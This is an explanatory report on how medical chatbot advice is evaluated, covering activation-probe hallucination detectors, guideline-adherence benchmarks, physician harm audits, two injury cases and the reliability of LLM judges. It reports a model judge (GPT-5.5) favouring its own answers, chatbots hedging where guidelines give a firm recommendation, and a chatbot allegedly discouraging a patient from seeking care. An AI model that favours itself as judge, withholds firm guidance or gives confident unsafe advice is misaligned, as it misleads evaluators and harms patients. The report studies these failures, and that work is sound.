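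Simpler measures of confidence can work on short answers. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, the probability GPT-4o assigned to its chosen exam answer separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.87. However, an exam answer is a single choice, unlike most chatbot advice.

### Classifiers that read internal activations

Each layer of a language model calculates a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token it processes. A classifier can learn which patterns of activations tend to accompany errors. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability.

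Obeso and colleagues trained such classifiers to flag invented names, dates, references and similar details as the model writes them. Claude 4 Sonnet labelled the training examples using web search. The table shows results for Llama-3.3-70B on short trivia answers and on HealthBench, which the training data did not include.

| Method | AUC, trivia | AUC, HealthBench | Hallucinated details found on HealthBench, with 10% false alarms |
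|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.81 | 0.60 | 26% |
| Linear probe | 0.95 | 0.87 | 65% |
| Probe that also adjusts the model | 0.98 | 0.91 | 71% |

The best classifier is far better than semantic entropy on health answers, but it would still raise many false alarms. If 100 of 1,000 details were hallucinated, it would catch 71 and wrongly flag 90 of the other 900, so fewer than half of its warnings would be right. The labels also contain errors. In a check with deliberately inserted mistakes, the labelling system found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

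Invented testing intervals may be harder to detect than these results suggest. Obeso and colleagues designed the method to detect details that are false in themselves, and they warn that it may miss wrong relationships between real things. For example, potassium tests and three-month intervals are both real, so the only error may be recommending that interval for that test in that patient. The classifiers were also trained on labels based on a general web search, so their results don't show whether a particular guideline supports the advice.

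In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested three small medical models and Llama-3.1-8B on medical exam questions and questions about medical research abstracts. Their probe used the activations at the end of the question, before the model had generated any of the answer. It predicted hallucinated answers with AUCs from 0.77 to 0.86, so a system could in principle run a search or abstain before writing anything.

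The researchers then tried to reduce hallucinations by changing the activations that were most informative for the probe. This did not work reliably, and it was not meaningfully better than changing random neurons. The activations can therefore help predict an error without giving the developer a way to correct it.

A classifier may not work on new questions. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that detectors performed close to chance on data unlike their training data. Obeso and colleagues had much better results on unfamiliar health questions, perhaps because they trained theirs on a large and varied set of long answers. A hospital would need to test a classifier on its own clinicians' questions before relying on it.

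### What outsiders can test

A closed chatbot limits these tests because its developer controls the model, the search and the instructions.

| Test | On a closed chatbot, an outsider can … | The developer can also … |
|---|---|---|
| Read the search log | See the queries and addresses that the developer discloses | Record the exact text the model received |
| Remove passages | Switch off search or block websites, where the product allows it | Remove one passage and keep the rest |
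| Alter a fact | Paste an altered passage into the question | Alter a passage that the search returned |
| Measure semantic entropy | Ask the same question repeatedly in new chats | Run the test automatically before answering |
| Read activations | Do nothing directly | Train a classifier on the model itself |

OpenAI's API lets users block up to 100 websites from a search, so an outside evaluator can approximate the removal test by blocking the guideline publisher's site and asking again. The search may still find the same recommendation elsewhere. Results from the API may also differ from those in the ChatGPT app, which can use different instructions and search settings.

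Pasting an altered passage into the question is a weaker test than altering a search result, because the model may give text supplied by the user more weight than one of many retrieved pages. Only someone who controls the retrieval step can change "three" to "five" in a search result and keep everything else the same.

Semantic entropy can be calculated from a model's answers alone by counting how often each meaning occurs. *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy* applies this method to models that interpret medical images, and notes that closed models don't give outsiders the internal information that other methods need.

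Obeso and colleagues found that a classifier built on one model usually lost only 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUC on text from another. An outsider without access to a closed chatbot's activations could therefore run the chatbot's answer through an open model and classify that model's activations instead. The classifier might flag a doubtful dose, but it couldn't show whether the chatbot took the dose from a retrieved page.

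## Comparing advice with published guidelines and grading its harm

An evaluator can also ignore the chatbot's sources and check whether any recognised guideline supports the advice. This works even when an answer has no citations, and it can catch advice copied from an unreliable page. The evaluator has to choose the guidelines, find the recommendation that fits the patient, and decide whether the advice agrees with it, conflicts with it or addresses something it doesn't cover.

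An early study, *Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots for Cancer Treatment Information* (Chen, Kann and colleagues, 2023), tested GPT-3.5's advice on treating breast, prostate and lung cancer. The researchers wrote 26 descriptions of a diagnosis, put each into four differently worded questions, and compared the 104 answers with guidelines from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of US cancer centres. They used the 2021 edition because the model's training data ended that year.

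Of the 104 answers, 102 recommended a treatment. All 102 included at least one treatment that agreed with the guidelines, but 35 (34%) also included at least one that didn't. In 13 answers the model recommended something that was not part of any recommended treatment, such as local treatment for advanced disease. An evaluator who checked only whether each answer contained a guideline treatment would have marked all 102 correct. The comparison was also hard for specialists, since the three oncologists who scored each answer were unanimous on only 62% of the scores.

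### Identifying a recommendation and following it

GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and later studies have automated the comparison to cover far more of medicine. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (Tan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) introduces CPGBench, a test built from 32,155 recommendations covering 24 specialties. The recommendations come from 3,418 guidelines published between 2015 and August 2025 in nine countries and regions and by two international organisations.

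For each recommendation, a language model wrote a conversation of several turns that applied it correctly. In the detection task, the model under test read the conversation, identified the recommendation and named the guideline it came from. In the adherence task, the researchers removed the reply that applied the recommendation, and the model under test wrote its own. An LLM judge scored the results.

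| Model | Identified the recommendation | Named the right guideline | Followed the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5% | 29.7% | 63.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.6% | 13.2% | 50.0% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B (medical) | 71.1% | 4.8% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.8% | 8.0% | 45.9% |
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 7.9% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.0% | 4.2% | 37.3% |
| Huatuo-o1-7B (medical) | 77.3% | 3.6% | 29.5% |
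| Llama3-8B | 79.4% | 5.3% | 21.8% |

GPT-5 and Llama3-8B, a small open model, identified almost the same share of recommendations, but GPT-5 followed nearly three times as many. Identifying a recommendation is easier because it is already in the conversation. To follow one, the model has to produce it without a reminder, at the right point and for the right patient. A chatbot's score on a quiz about guideline content is therefore a poor predictor of whether its advice will match the guideline.

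Advice can score low on adherence and still be supported, because the judge looked for one particular recommendation. A reply could fail by contradicting that recommendation, leaving it out, or following another country's guideline.

The models did worst at naming guidelines. For about half of all recommendations, and possibly more, GPT-5 identified the content but not the guideline's title. The scoring may be somewhat strict, because several guidelines can contain the same advice and a model might have named a different one. Even so, a doctor who looked up only the title a chatbot gave from memory would often open the wrong document, fail to find the advice and conclude that nothing supported it. An evaluator should therefore search the relevant guidelines independently.

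Tan and colleagues had 56 clinicians check the automated steps. The clinicians found nearly all the extracted information correct and more than 99% of the conversations suitable. Their agreement with the LLM judge ranged from 0.62 to 0.84, depending on the task. The eight models date from April 2024 to August 2025, so newer ones may score higher.

### Advice on preventive care

Johnson and Gaissmaier, in *Measuring Consistency Between Large Language Models’ Responses to Preventive Care Queries* (2026), measured how much newer models had improved. They used all 142 recommendations that were on the US Preventive Services Task Force website in May 2025. They had GPT-4o turn each one into a question from someone the recommendation covers, such as a 70-year-old man who has smoked and asks whether he needs screening for an abdominal aortic aneurysm, a dangerous swelling of the body's main artery.

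The researchers tested 28 models in 2025 and 10 in 2026. Three were tested in both years, so the total is 35 different models. GPT-4.1-mini judged twice whether each answer matched the recommendation, and the main results include only the answers on which its two judgments agreed.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Best model | 89 of 133 (67%) | 122 of 139 (88%) |
| Lowest-scoring model | 61 of 135 (45%) | 69 of 137 (50%) |
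| Best model when asked for the task force's grade | 122 of 142 (86%) | 134 of 142 (94%) |

The best score rose by 21 percentage points in a year. In 2026 it reached 96% with a prompt for step-by-step reasoning and 91% with a follow-up question to clarify the first answer. The two verdicts from GPT-4.1-mini agreed closely (coefficients of 0.89 and 0.94), which shows that the judge was consistent but doesn't establish that it was right.

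Most mismatches in this study occurred because the model avoided a definite recommendation, not because it invented a dose or interval. If the task force firmly recommends a screening test and the chatbot replies that the decision depends on the patient's preferences, the answer fails, even though it may contain no unsupported advice.

Caution is the right answer for 58 of the 142 recommendations, because the task force concludes that there isn't enough evidence to weigh the benefits against the harms. A program that replied "the evidence is insufficient" to every question would match about 41% of the recommendations, not far below the lowest-scoring model of 2025. An overall score therefore can't show whether a model is cautious on the right questions.

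An official statement that evidence is insufficient also differs from a guideline that omits a testing interval, because a chatbot can cite the statement when it declines to recommend a test.

### Choosing what counts as agreement

Whether advice agrees with published guidelines depends on which guidelines the evaluator accepts. For example, the 81 mg dose of aspirin in pregnancy agrees with US guidance but not with some international bodies' guidance. Accepting any recognised guideline avoids penalising a chatbot for following a different authority. But it also accepts advice that combines the starting date from one guideline with the dose from another, a combination no medical body recommends. A stricter evaluator would choose the guideline that applies where the patient lives and use it for the entire answer.

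Guidelines also go out of date while researchers are using them. Johnson and Gaissmaier compared answers from 2026 with recommendations collected in May 2025, so a model that correctly gave a newer recommendation could have lost a point. CPGBench's ten-year range could include both an old edition and its replacement, such as the World Health Organization's hepatitis B guidelines of 2015 and 2024. An evaluator needs to record the edition as well as the title, and to check that it is still current before each round of tests.

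Because many guidelines say little about monitoring, the evaluator also has to decide how to count advice they don't address. Suppose a chatbot gives ten pieces of advice, of which the guideline supports six, contradicts one and doesn't mention three. The evaluator can calculate either of two rates:

share supported = 6 / 10 = 60%

agreement where the guideline takes a position = 6 / (6 + 1) = 86%

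The lower figure doesn't distinguish a sensible blood test that the guideline doesn't mention from a treatment that the guideline advises against. The higher figure doesn't show unsupported additions. Reporting all three counts avoids both problems.

To find both unsupported advice and omissions, an evaluation has to compare answers with guidelines in both directions. Chen and colleagues started with the treatments in each answer and looked for them in the guidelines, which finds unsupported advice but can miss a treatment the answer should have included. Tan and colleagues started with a recommendation and looked for it in the answer, which detects its omission, but a model could get full marks while adding three invented intervals. The preventive care study has the same limitation, so its 88% and 96% are poor measures of how much unsupported detail the answers contained.

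### Physicians' verdicts on 888 answers

None of these comparisons measures whether the advice could hurt someone. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) had physicians judge this. The researchers put 222 questions to four chatbots through their public web pages, almost all between September and December 2024. The questions covered internal medicine, women's health and children's health, and some were as short as "How do I get rid of my headache?"

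Fifteen physicians, who didn't know which chatbot had written each answer, compared the answers with what a board-certified specialist would write. An answer counted as problematic if it fell below that standard for any reason, including poor writing, and as unsafe if any part of it could harm a patient who acted on it.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave problematic answers 21.6% of the time, Gemini 1.5 Flash 27.5%, GPT-4o 31.5% and Llama 43.2%. Unsafe answers were much less common, at 5.0% for Claude, 13.1% for Llama and 13.5% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o gave fewer problematic answers than Llama but about as many unsafe ones, which a single quality score would not have shown.

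Some of the unsafe advice was wrong. Gemini suggested that a mother with herpes could feed her baby milk expressed from the affected breast, which could give the baby a potentially fatal infection. Other advice suited some patients but endangered others. When asked how to lower blood pressure quickly, Gemini suggested eating more potassium-rich food. This is standard advice for high blood pressure and would probably have passed a comparison with guidelines, but it could cause a dangerous heart rhythm in someone with kidney disease. Several answers recommended giving children water without mentioning that water can be fatal to young infants.

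The most common fault was failing to ask for information that would have changed the answer. All four chatbots gave poor advice about bleeding in pregnancy, where the likely causes depend on how far the pregnancy has advanced. A chatbot that didn't ask about this could give an answer that a guideline supported in every sentence but that applied to the wrong stage of pregnancy.

Draelos and colleagues calculate that even if only 5% of answers were unsafe, chatbots would give more than two million unsafe answers a month in the United States. This estimate is shaky because it counts each of the 43 million people who ask a chatbot about health at least once a month as one question. It also applies a rate from questions the researchers chose because advice on diagnosis and treatment carries the most risk. Only one physician judged each answer, so it's unknown how often another would have disagreed.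 Newer models have since replaced all four chatbots.

### The BMJ Open audit

Tiller and colleagues (2026) found a higher rate of problematic answers in their *BMJ Open* audit, *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation*. In February 2025, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek 50 questions each about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Half the questions were closed, often with one correct answer, and half were open-ended and typically asked for a list.

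According to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, two experts in each subject rated the answers and found 49.6% problematic, including 19.6% that were highly problematic. The published percentages and counts give this breakdown:

| Type of question | Not problematic | Somewhat problematic | Highly problematic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 75 | 41 | 9 |
| Open-ended | 51 | 34 | 40 |
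| All | 126 | 75 | 49 |

Open-ended questions produced more than four times as many highly problematic answers as closed-ended ones. A request for a list gives a chatbot more chances to include something ineffective or dangerous, and patients often ask this kind of question. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition and athletic performance.

The 49.6% can't be compared directly with the rates that Draelos and colleagues found. The audit's researchers classed an answer as problematic if it could plausibly lead a member of the public to ineffective treatment or harm, according to *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, a press release from the publisher, BMJ Group. This included useless but harmless advice. The researchers also worded the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, and acknowledge that this may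 have overstated how common the problem is.

The press release also reports that 29 of Grok's 50 answers were highly problematic, but that figure probably includes its somewhat problematic answers. Otherwise, the other four chatbots together would have given only 20 highly problematic answers, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that overall quality didn't differ significantly among the five.

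For each closed question, the researchers asked for ten scientific references. The chatbots supplied about 81% of the number requested, according to Daily Sabah's *Popular AI chatbots often give problematic health advice*. The median completeness score was 40%, and the middle half of the scores ranged from 20% to 67%. No chatbot produced a fully accurate list, because of invented references and other errors. These scores assess the references themselves, not whether the real articles among them supported the advice. Searching the web would probably reduce the number of invented references, as it reduced dead links in the SourceCheckup study.

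The chatbots refused only two of the 250 questions. The press release describes the answers as confident, with few caveats, but the counts in eWeek's *Grok Had Highest Share of ‘Highly Problematic’ Health Answers* add up to 179 answers that recommended consulting a health professional, from 28 of ChatGPT's 50 to 44 of Gemini's. Both descriptions can be accurate if an answer states doubtful advice firmly and then suggests seeing a doctor. Readers can't tell from such a general warning which sentence to doubt.

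### Guideline agreement and harm in Kenyan clinics

Clinicians in routine practice give a chatbot more than a one-line question, and they can reject its advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) studied this at 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. The clinics had added a button to their electronic records that sent the patient's details, without names, to GPT-4o and returned several paragraphs of advice. The model could not retrieve documents and was not given the Kenyan guidelines. Most of the clinics' staff were clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe but are not physicians.

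A panel of Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 consultations from July to September 2024. They judged that the advice agreed with local guidelines in 1,455 of them (99%), but also found actively harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%). They classed 37 of these as major safety concerns and 78 as minor.

Only 14 responses disagreed with the guidelines, so at least 101 of the 115 harmful responses had been judged to agree with them.

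The questions about guideline agreement and harm had different standards. The 99% includes responses that only "mostly" agreed with the guidelines, so a long response could pass with one bad recommendation in it. Reviewers grading harm singled out that recommendation. Advice can also follow the guideline for the wrong disease. If a child has asthma and the model suggests pneumonia, it may recommend the correct antibiotic for pneumonia and still harm the child. The most common problem in the harmful responses was inappropriate medication, which reviewers found in 54. They found a missing critical diagnosis in 37 and incorrect diagnoses in 17.

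Some of the harm ratings are also uncertain. One reviewer contributed 10 of the 37 major cases. When the researchers re-examined the major cases, they found that many were judgement calls rather than clear errors, and most involved omissions. For example, the model might endorse an unsuitable treatment that the clinician had already written down. Calling that failure "actively harmful" is misleading, although it could still harm a patient. Follow-up reviews found no adverse outcomes from any of the 115 responses.

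GPT-4o's 99% is far higher than the 42% it scored for following recommendations in CPGBench. The Kenyan physicians judged whether a whole response was broadly in line with the guidelines, while Tan and colleagues looked for one specific recommendation. The clinics also saw many common problems, such as coughs and stomach complaints, whereas CPGBench covers every specialty. A developer could quote either number accurately, but neither measures how often a particular dose is supported.

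The reviewers found hallucinations, which they defined as fabricated or clinically inaccurate information, in 50 responses (3.4%). Many were misread abbreviations. For example, the model expanded "FGC", which meant "fair general condition", to "female genital circumcision". More than twice as many responses were potentially harmful, so most of those can't have contained hallucinations, and a filter that removed every hallucination would have left them unchanged.

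Before anyone used the tool, 547 of the clinicians' 1,469 notes (37%) already raised a safety concern, and the advice led clinicians to reduce or remove a risk in 118 cases. But when the model gave harmful advice, the final notes contained at least part of it 58% of the time (67 cases). Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were more likely to act on harmful advice than on beneficial advice, which they followed about 22% of the time. That comparison may exaggerate the difference, because if the model endorsed a mistake already in a clinician's note, the clinician could appear to have adopted the advice without changing anything.

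The clinics later ran a randomised trial of a newer version of the tool, with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. According to ReachMD, documentation and treatment planning improved, but the main outcome for patients showed no measurable short-term difference. Reviewers' ratings of advice, good or bad, are therefore weak evidence about what happens to patients.

### Two reported injuries

Individual cases can show an actual injury, but it is harder to establish what the chatbot contributed. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. His blood contained 1,700 mg/L of bromide, compared with a normal range of 0.9 to 7.3, and he had paranoia and hallucinations that improved with treatment over a three-week stay. The chatbot's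 role is known only from the man, who said he had replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months after consulting ChatGPT about alternatives to chloride. His doctors never saw the conversation. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know. Bromide can replace chloride in some uses, such as cleaning, so without the original conversation nobody can tell whether ChatGPT recommended eating it or gave reasonable chemistry that the man applied to his diet.

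The evidence in the Florida case includes chat messages, but the plaintiff's lawyers selected them. On 22 July 2026 Scott Winters, a pastor, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over advice from GPT-4o. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) alleges that the chatbot diagnosed a nervous system disorder, encouraged him to stay in a recliner and discouraged him from seeking care, until blood clots in his lungs nearly killed him in July 2025. It quotes a message, sent shortly before he went to hospital, that called tenderness in his groin "not something dangerous". It also alleges that ChatGPT told him his dizzy spells would be serious only after 8 to 10 more episodes, a threshold for which the complaint mentions no medical source. The complaint quotes hospital notes, including one in which a doctor rejected the chatbot's diagnosis, and reports that his doctors attributed the clots to immobility.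 If accurate, those records would support the injury and its medical cause, but not the claim that he would have moved more or sought help earlier without ChatGPT. The complaint also says that an emergency crew examined him after a dizzy spell in June and told him he appeared stable. *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson told Reuters that ChatGPT is not a doctor and should never replace medical care, and that treating chatbots as the whole story oversimplifies people's medical decisions.

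## How far the judges of support can be trusted

Most published rates of unsupported advice depend on an LLM judge, so a judge that is consistently too strict or too lenient distorts every rate it produces. To test a judge, researchers have people assess some of the same claims and count how often the verdicts match. When Wu and colleagues tested SourceCheckup, its judge matched the doctors' consensus on 88% of a sample.

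Raw agreement like this is hard to interpret, because two raters who merely guessed would still agree on some claims. If both called a random half of the claims supported, they would agree 50% of the time. If both called a random 90% supported, they would agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Agreement of 88% gives a kappa of 0.76 if the agreement expected by chance is 50%, but only 0.33 if it is 82%.

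According to Stanford HAI, SourceCheckup's judge agreed with the doctors' consensus more often than the doctors agreed with each other. This comparison favors the judge, because a consensus cancels out some individual mistakes, so it is easier to match than one doctor's verdict.

### A judge and two annotators

*Verifiable by Construction* gives enough detail to calculate a kappa by hand. Two authors each labelled 70 claims without seeing the verdicts of the judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The table compares the first annotator with the judge.

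| Annotator's verdict | Judge: full support | Judge: partial | Judge: neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full support | 30 | 4 | 0 | 34 |
| Partial | 0 | 26 | 2 | 28 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 30 | 30 | 10 | 70 |

The judge and the first annotator agreed on 64 of the 70 claims, or 91.4%. Their totals for each label give a chance agreement of (34 × 30 + 28 × 30 + 8 × 10) / 70² = 0.396, so kappa is (0.914 − 0.396) / (1 − 0.396) = 0.86. Kappa was 0.81 between the judge and the second annotator and 0.85 between the two annotators, so the judge agreed with each annotator about as well as the annotators agreed with each other.

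Whenever the judge disagreed with an annotator, the judge was stricter. Both annotators accepted all 30 of its full-support verdicts, but they thought 4 or 5 of its 30 partial verdicts should have been full. If the same share of Claude Opus 5's partial verdicts were too strict, its rate of full support would rise from 38% to between 46% and 48%, still far below GPT-5.4's, which would rise from 77% to about 80%. This adjustment is rough because it depends on only 30 claims.

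Two other models also judged all the claims. Kappa with DeepSeek was 0.79 for GPT-5-mini and 0.65 for Grok 4.3. The table shows the share of claims that each judge rated fully supported.

| Model that wrote the answers | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5-mini | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.9% | 76.3% | 64.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.5% | 67.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 37.8% | 38.9% | 29.6% |

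All three judges put these models in the same order, but their rates differ by up to 20 percentage points. Someone who compared Grok's 64% for GPT-5.4 with DeepSeek's 74% for Gemini would wrongly conclude that Gemini did better. Two judges can also give similar rates while disagreeing about individual claims. DeepSeek and GPT-5-mini gave GPT-5.4 almost the same rate because their disagreements in each direction nearly cancelled out, but their kappa on its claims was only 0.62.

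Models that agree well with doctors about short quotations may agree less well about longer sources. In the MedCite study, models' agreement with doctors about cited documents was only 0.26 to 0.59.

### Support is easier to agree on than truth

Krippendorff's alpha (α) is a related measure that also works with more than two raters and with missing ratings:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

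On an ordered scale, this measure of agreement can treat ratings that are close together as a smaller disagreement than ratings that are far apart. Kim and colleagues used it to measure how well pairs of experts agreed on the four tasks in their retrieval study.

| Task | Items | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Match a reference to a retrieved passage | 416 | 0.93 |
| Decide whether a passage supports a must-have statement | 1,280 | 0.76 |
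| Decide whether an answer includes a must-have statement | 328 | 0.74 |
| Decide whether a statement is true | 972 | 0.51 |

The experts agreed most when they could compare one text with another. They agreed much less on whether a statement was true, a judgment that partly depends on each clinician's knowledge and experience. However, Kim and colleagues merged full and partial support before calculating alpha for the two middle tasks, which removed a difficult distinction. The same distinction separates Opus 5 from GPT-5.4 in the quotation study.

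Experts with an alpha of 0.51 could still agree on about 95% of statements, because alpha measures disagreement relative to chance. Suppose each expert marked 5% of statements as false. Chance disagreement would be 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5%, so an alpha of 0.51 would mean that they actually disagreed on about 4.7%. But of the 50 statements in every 1,000 that each expert marked false, only about 27 would be the same. Experts can therefore agree on most statements and still disagree a lot about which advice is wrong.

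### Physicians compare whole answers

In many evaluations, judges choose the better answer overall instead of checking individual claims. The Real-POCQi study by Feng and colleagues tested physicians and LLM judges on this task, using 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence. The researchers left out follow-up questions and had Claude Opus 4.6 lightly reword the rest to protect privacy.

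The 149 physicians received questions from their own specialties and compared pairs of unlabelled answers on a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". They made 1,156 comparisons in total, rating each pair on five dimensions. The main measure was:

win difference = (wins − losses) / comparisons

For example, physicians judged OpenEvidence more accurate than GPT-5.5 in 45% of comparisons and less accurate in 15%, with ties in the rest. That is a win difference of 30 percentage points. The table shows each system's average win difference against the other three when physicians saw no citations.

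| Dimension | OpenEvidence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +24.7 | −21.1 | −1.5 | −2.1 |
| Clinical utility | +29.6 | −19.4 | −13.7 | +3.5 |
| Source quality | +38.8 | −22.1 | −14.1 | −2.7 |
| Verifiability | +26.2 | −18.0 | −8.6 | +0.5 |
| Completeness | +30.9 | −30.2 | −3.8 | +3.1 |

OpenEvidence led on every dimension. Its accuracy lead was 34 points among physicians with an OpenEvidence account, 23 points among those without one, and 14 points on 187 questions from HealthBench.

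OpenEvidence's largest lead was for source quality, which these physicians rated without seeing the sources. They had to rely on the text, so an answer that named a society or a trial may have been enough to impress them. Among the physicians who did see citations, OpenEvidence's lead on verifiability was 60 points, compared with 26 among those who didn't. Citations made its answers look easier to verify, but the study didn't check whether the cited pages supported the advice.

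The physicians often disagreed. Kappa ranged from 0.23 to 0.38 on four dimensions and was only 0.09 on verifiability. Feng and colleagues also report agreement of 74% to 77%, but they counted ratings within one step of each other as agreement. Two physicians choosing at random among the five options would agree by that standard 52% of the time.

The overall ranking can still be valid even if two physicians often disagree about the same pair, because hundreds of ratings can clearly show a slight preference for one system. But a single physician's rating doesn't reliably show which of two answers is easier to verify.

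### LLM judges rank the systems differently

The researchers then had GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judge the same pairs of answers. They used Kendall's tau to compare each judge's ranking of the four systems with the physicians' ranking. Four systems form six pairs, and tau is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the number in the opposite order, divided by six. A random ranking would have three pairs in the same order as the physicians' ranking on average.

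| Judge | Average tau over five dimensions | Average pairs in the physicians' order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 4.4 of 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 3.8 of 6 |
| The models as a jury | −0.067 | 2.8 of 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 2.4 of 6 |

GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, especially on accuracy and clinical utility. Feng and colleagues write that the judges generally agreed with physicians about the best system. But GPT-5.5 and the jury each had a negative tau on at least one dimension, where they must have put a different system first. A judge that shares the physicians' first choice agrees with them on at least three pairs, so its tau can't be negative.

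Tau exaggerates some of the differences. The physicians rated Opus 4.8 and Gemini almost equally accurate, but a judge that reversed their order could still get a lower tau. The judges also used a minimal reasoning setting and saw only the question and the two answers. Even so, combining several models did not fix the problem. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* reports better results with a jury of LLMs on the narrower task of checking facts in clinical summaries, and concludes that such a jury can replicate expert judgement there.

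### Longer answers win more often

Answer length affected the physicians' ratings considerably. The table shows win differences when a system's answer was longer or shorter than its competitor's.

| System | Accuracy, longer | Accuracy, shorter | Completeness, longer | Completeness, shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +35.9 | +17.2 | +54.6 | +12.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | +2.1 | −23.2 | +29.2 | −41.4 |
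| Claude Opus 4.8 | +7.1 | −20.9 | +16.1 | −39.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +6.1 | −25.5 | +18.4 | −37.1 |

GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons, which probably contributed to its last-place finish. Length can't explain OpenEvidence's lead, since it also won when its answers were shorter. In Feng and colleagues' table, the swings with length are 25 to 43 points for source quality, mostly larger than those for accuracy, although they describe source quality as the dimension least sensitive to length.

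Physicians may reasonably prefer longer answers, which can include more of what they need. But this preference, like HealthBench's rubrics, can favour an invented testing interval over a correct statement that the guideline gives none. LLM judges may not correct for this, since they also tended to prefer longer answers when rating completeness.

### The opposite result in Nature Medicine

Another study from the same month reached the opposite conclusion. Its first version, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), found that the general-purpose models GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 outperformed two clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, on 1,000 questions from HealthBench and the exam set MedQA.

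According to the journal's *Peer Review File*, one reviewer called the study's design circular because OpenAI had developed HealthBench, GPT-4.1 (the only judge) and one of the top-performing models. Reviewers also warned that newer models might have been trained on the public questions. In response, the researchers replaced the single judge with a panel of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. All three were also among the models being evaluated, so the design was still circular. GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers in Real-POCQi, which suggests that this circularity matters.

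Twelve physicians scored six systems' answers to 100 private questions that clinicians had put to a GPT service at NYU Langone, a New York health system. Three physicians rated each answer from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written it. Gemini averaged 3.62, GPT-5.2 3.54 and Opus 4.6 3.52, compared with 3.27 for Google's AI Overviews, 3.24 for OpenEvidence and 3.17 for UpToDate. All twelve physicians ranked the general-purpose models above the clinical tools.

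These physicians also agreed poorly on individual answers, with an alpha of 0.10 to 0.20. Their agreement on whether an answer contained a hallucination looks much better, at 0.95, but this is a different measure, prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK). With two categories, PABAK is twice the raw agreement minus 1, so 0.95 means the physicians agreed on 97.5% of answers. Two physicians who each flagged 1.3% of answers at random would score about the same. The figure shows that the physicians rarely flagged hallucinations, but not that they flagged the same ones.

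| | Real-POCQi | Vishwanath and colleagues' physician test |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 620 from OpenEvidence users | 100 from users of a hospital's GPT service |
| Graders | 149, matched by specialty, in 36 states | 12, with no reported matching |
| Scoring | Two answers compared on five dimensions | Each answer scored separately on four |
| Recruitment | 12,000 emailed; 1.8% responded and 1.2% finished | A panel of 12 |
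| Possible conflicts | OpenEvidence co-developed the data collection plan, ran the survey and paid respondents | OpenEvidence alleges that the researchers were building a competing product |
| Access to OpenEvidence | API | Web browser |
| Published material | All questions, answers and ratings | Scoring rubric and sample questions |

The very low response rate is a weakness of Real-POCQi, because physicians who answer an email from OpenEvidence may not be typical. No author is affiliated with the company, and the lead author planned the statistical analysis in advance and ran it without knowing which system was which. These precautions guard against bias in the analysis, but not in the choice of questions or the recruitment.

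Each study also took its questions from users of the kind of product it found better. Clinicians may send different questions to OpenEvidence than to a general chatbot, and those questions could favour the product they were sent to. This can't fully explain the disagreement, because the studies also reached opposite results on HealthBench. Feng and colleagues had physicians compare the HealthBench answers, while Vishwanath and colleagues used LLM judges with rubrics. The systems differed too. In the *Nature Medicine* study, OpenEvidence's HealthBench answers dated from September 2025, five months before those of the general-purpose models.

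### The companies and researchers respond

OpenEvidence, valued at $17 billion according to AusDoc's *‘Irredeemable flaws’*, had a lot at stake in the dispute. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that the company accused the researchers of "a massive undisclosed conflict of interest" and demanded a retraction. The company claimed that they had asked to use its system to power an in-house product and that it had refused. Eric Oermann, one of the researchers, replied that they stood by the study and had disclosed relevant interests under the journal's policies.

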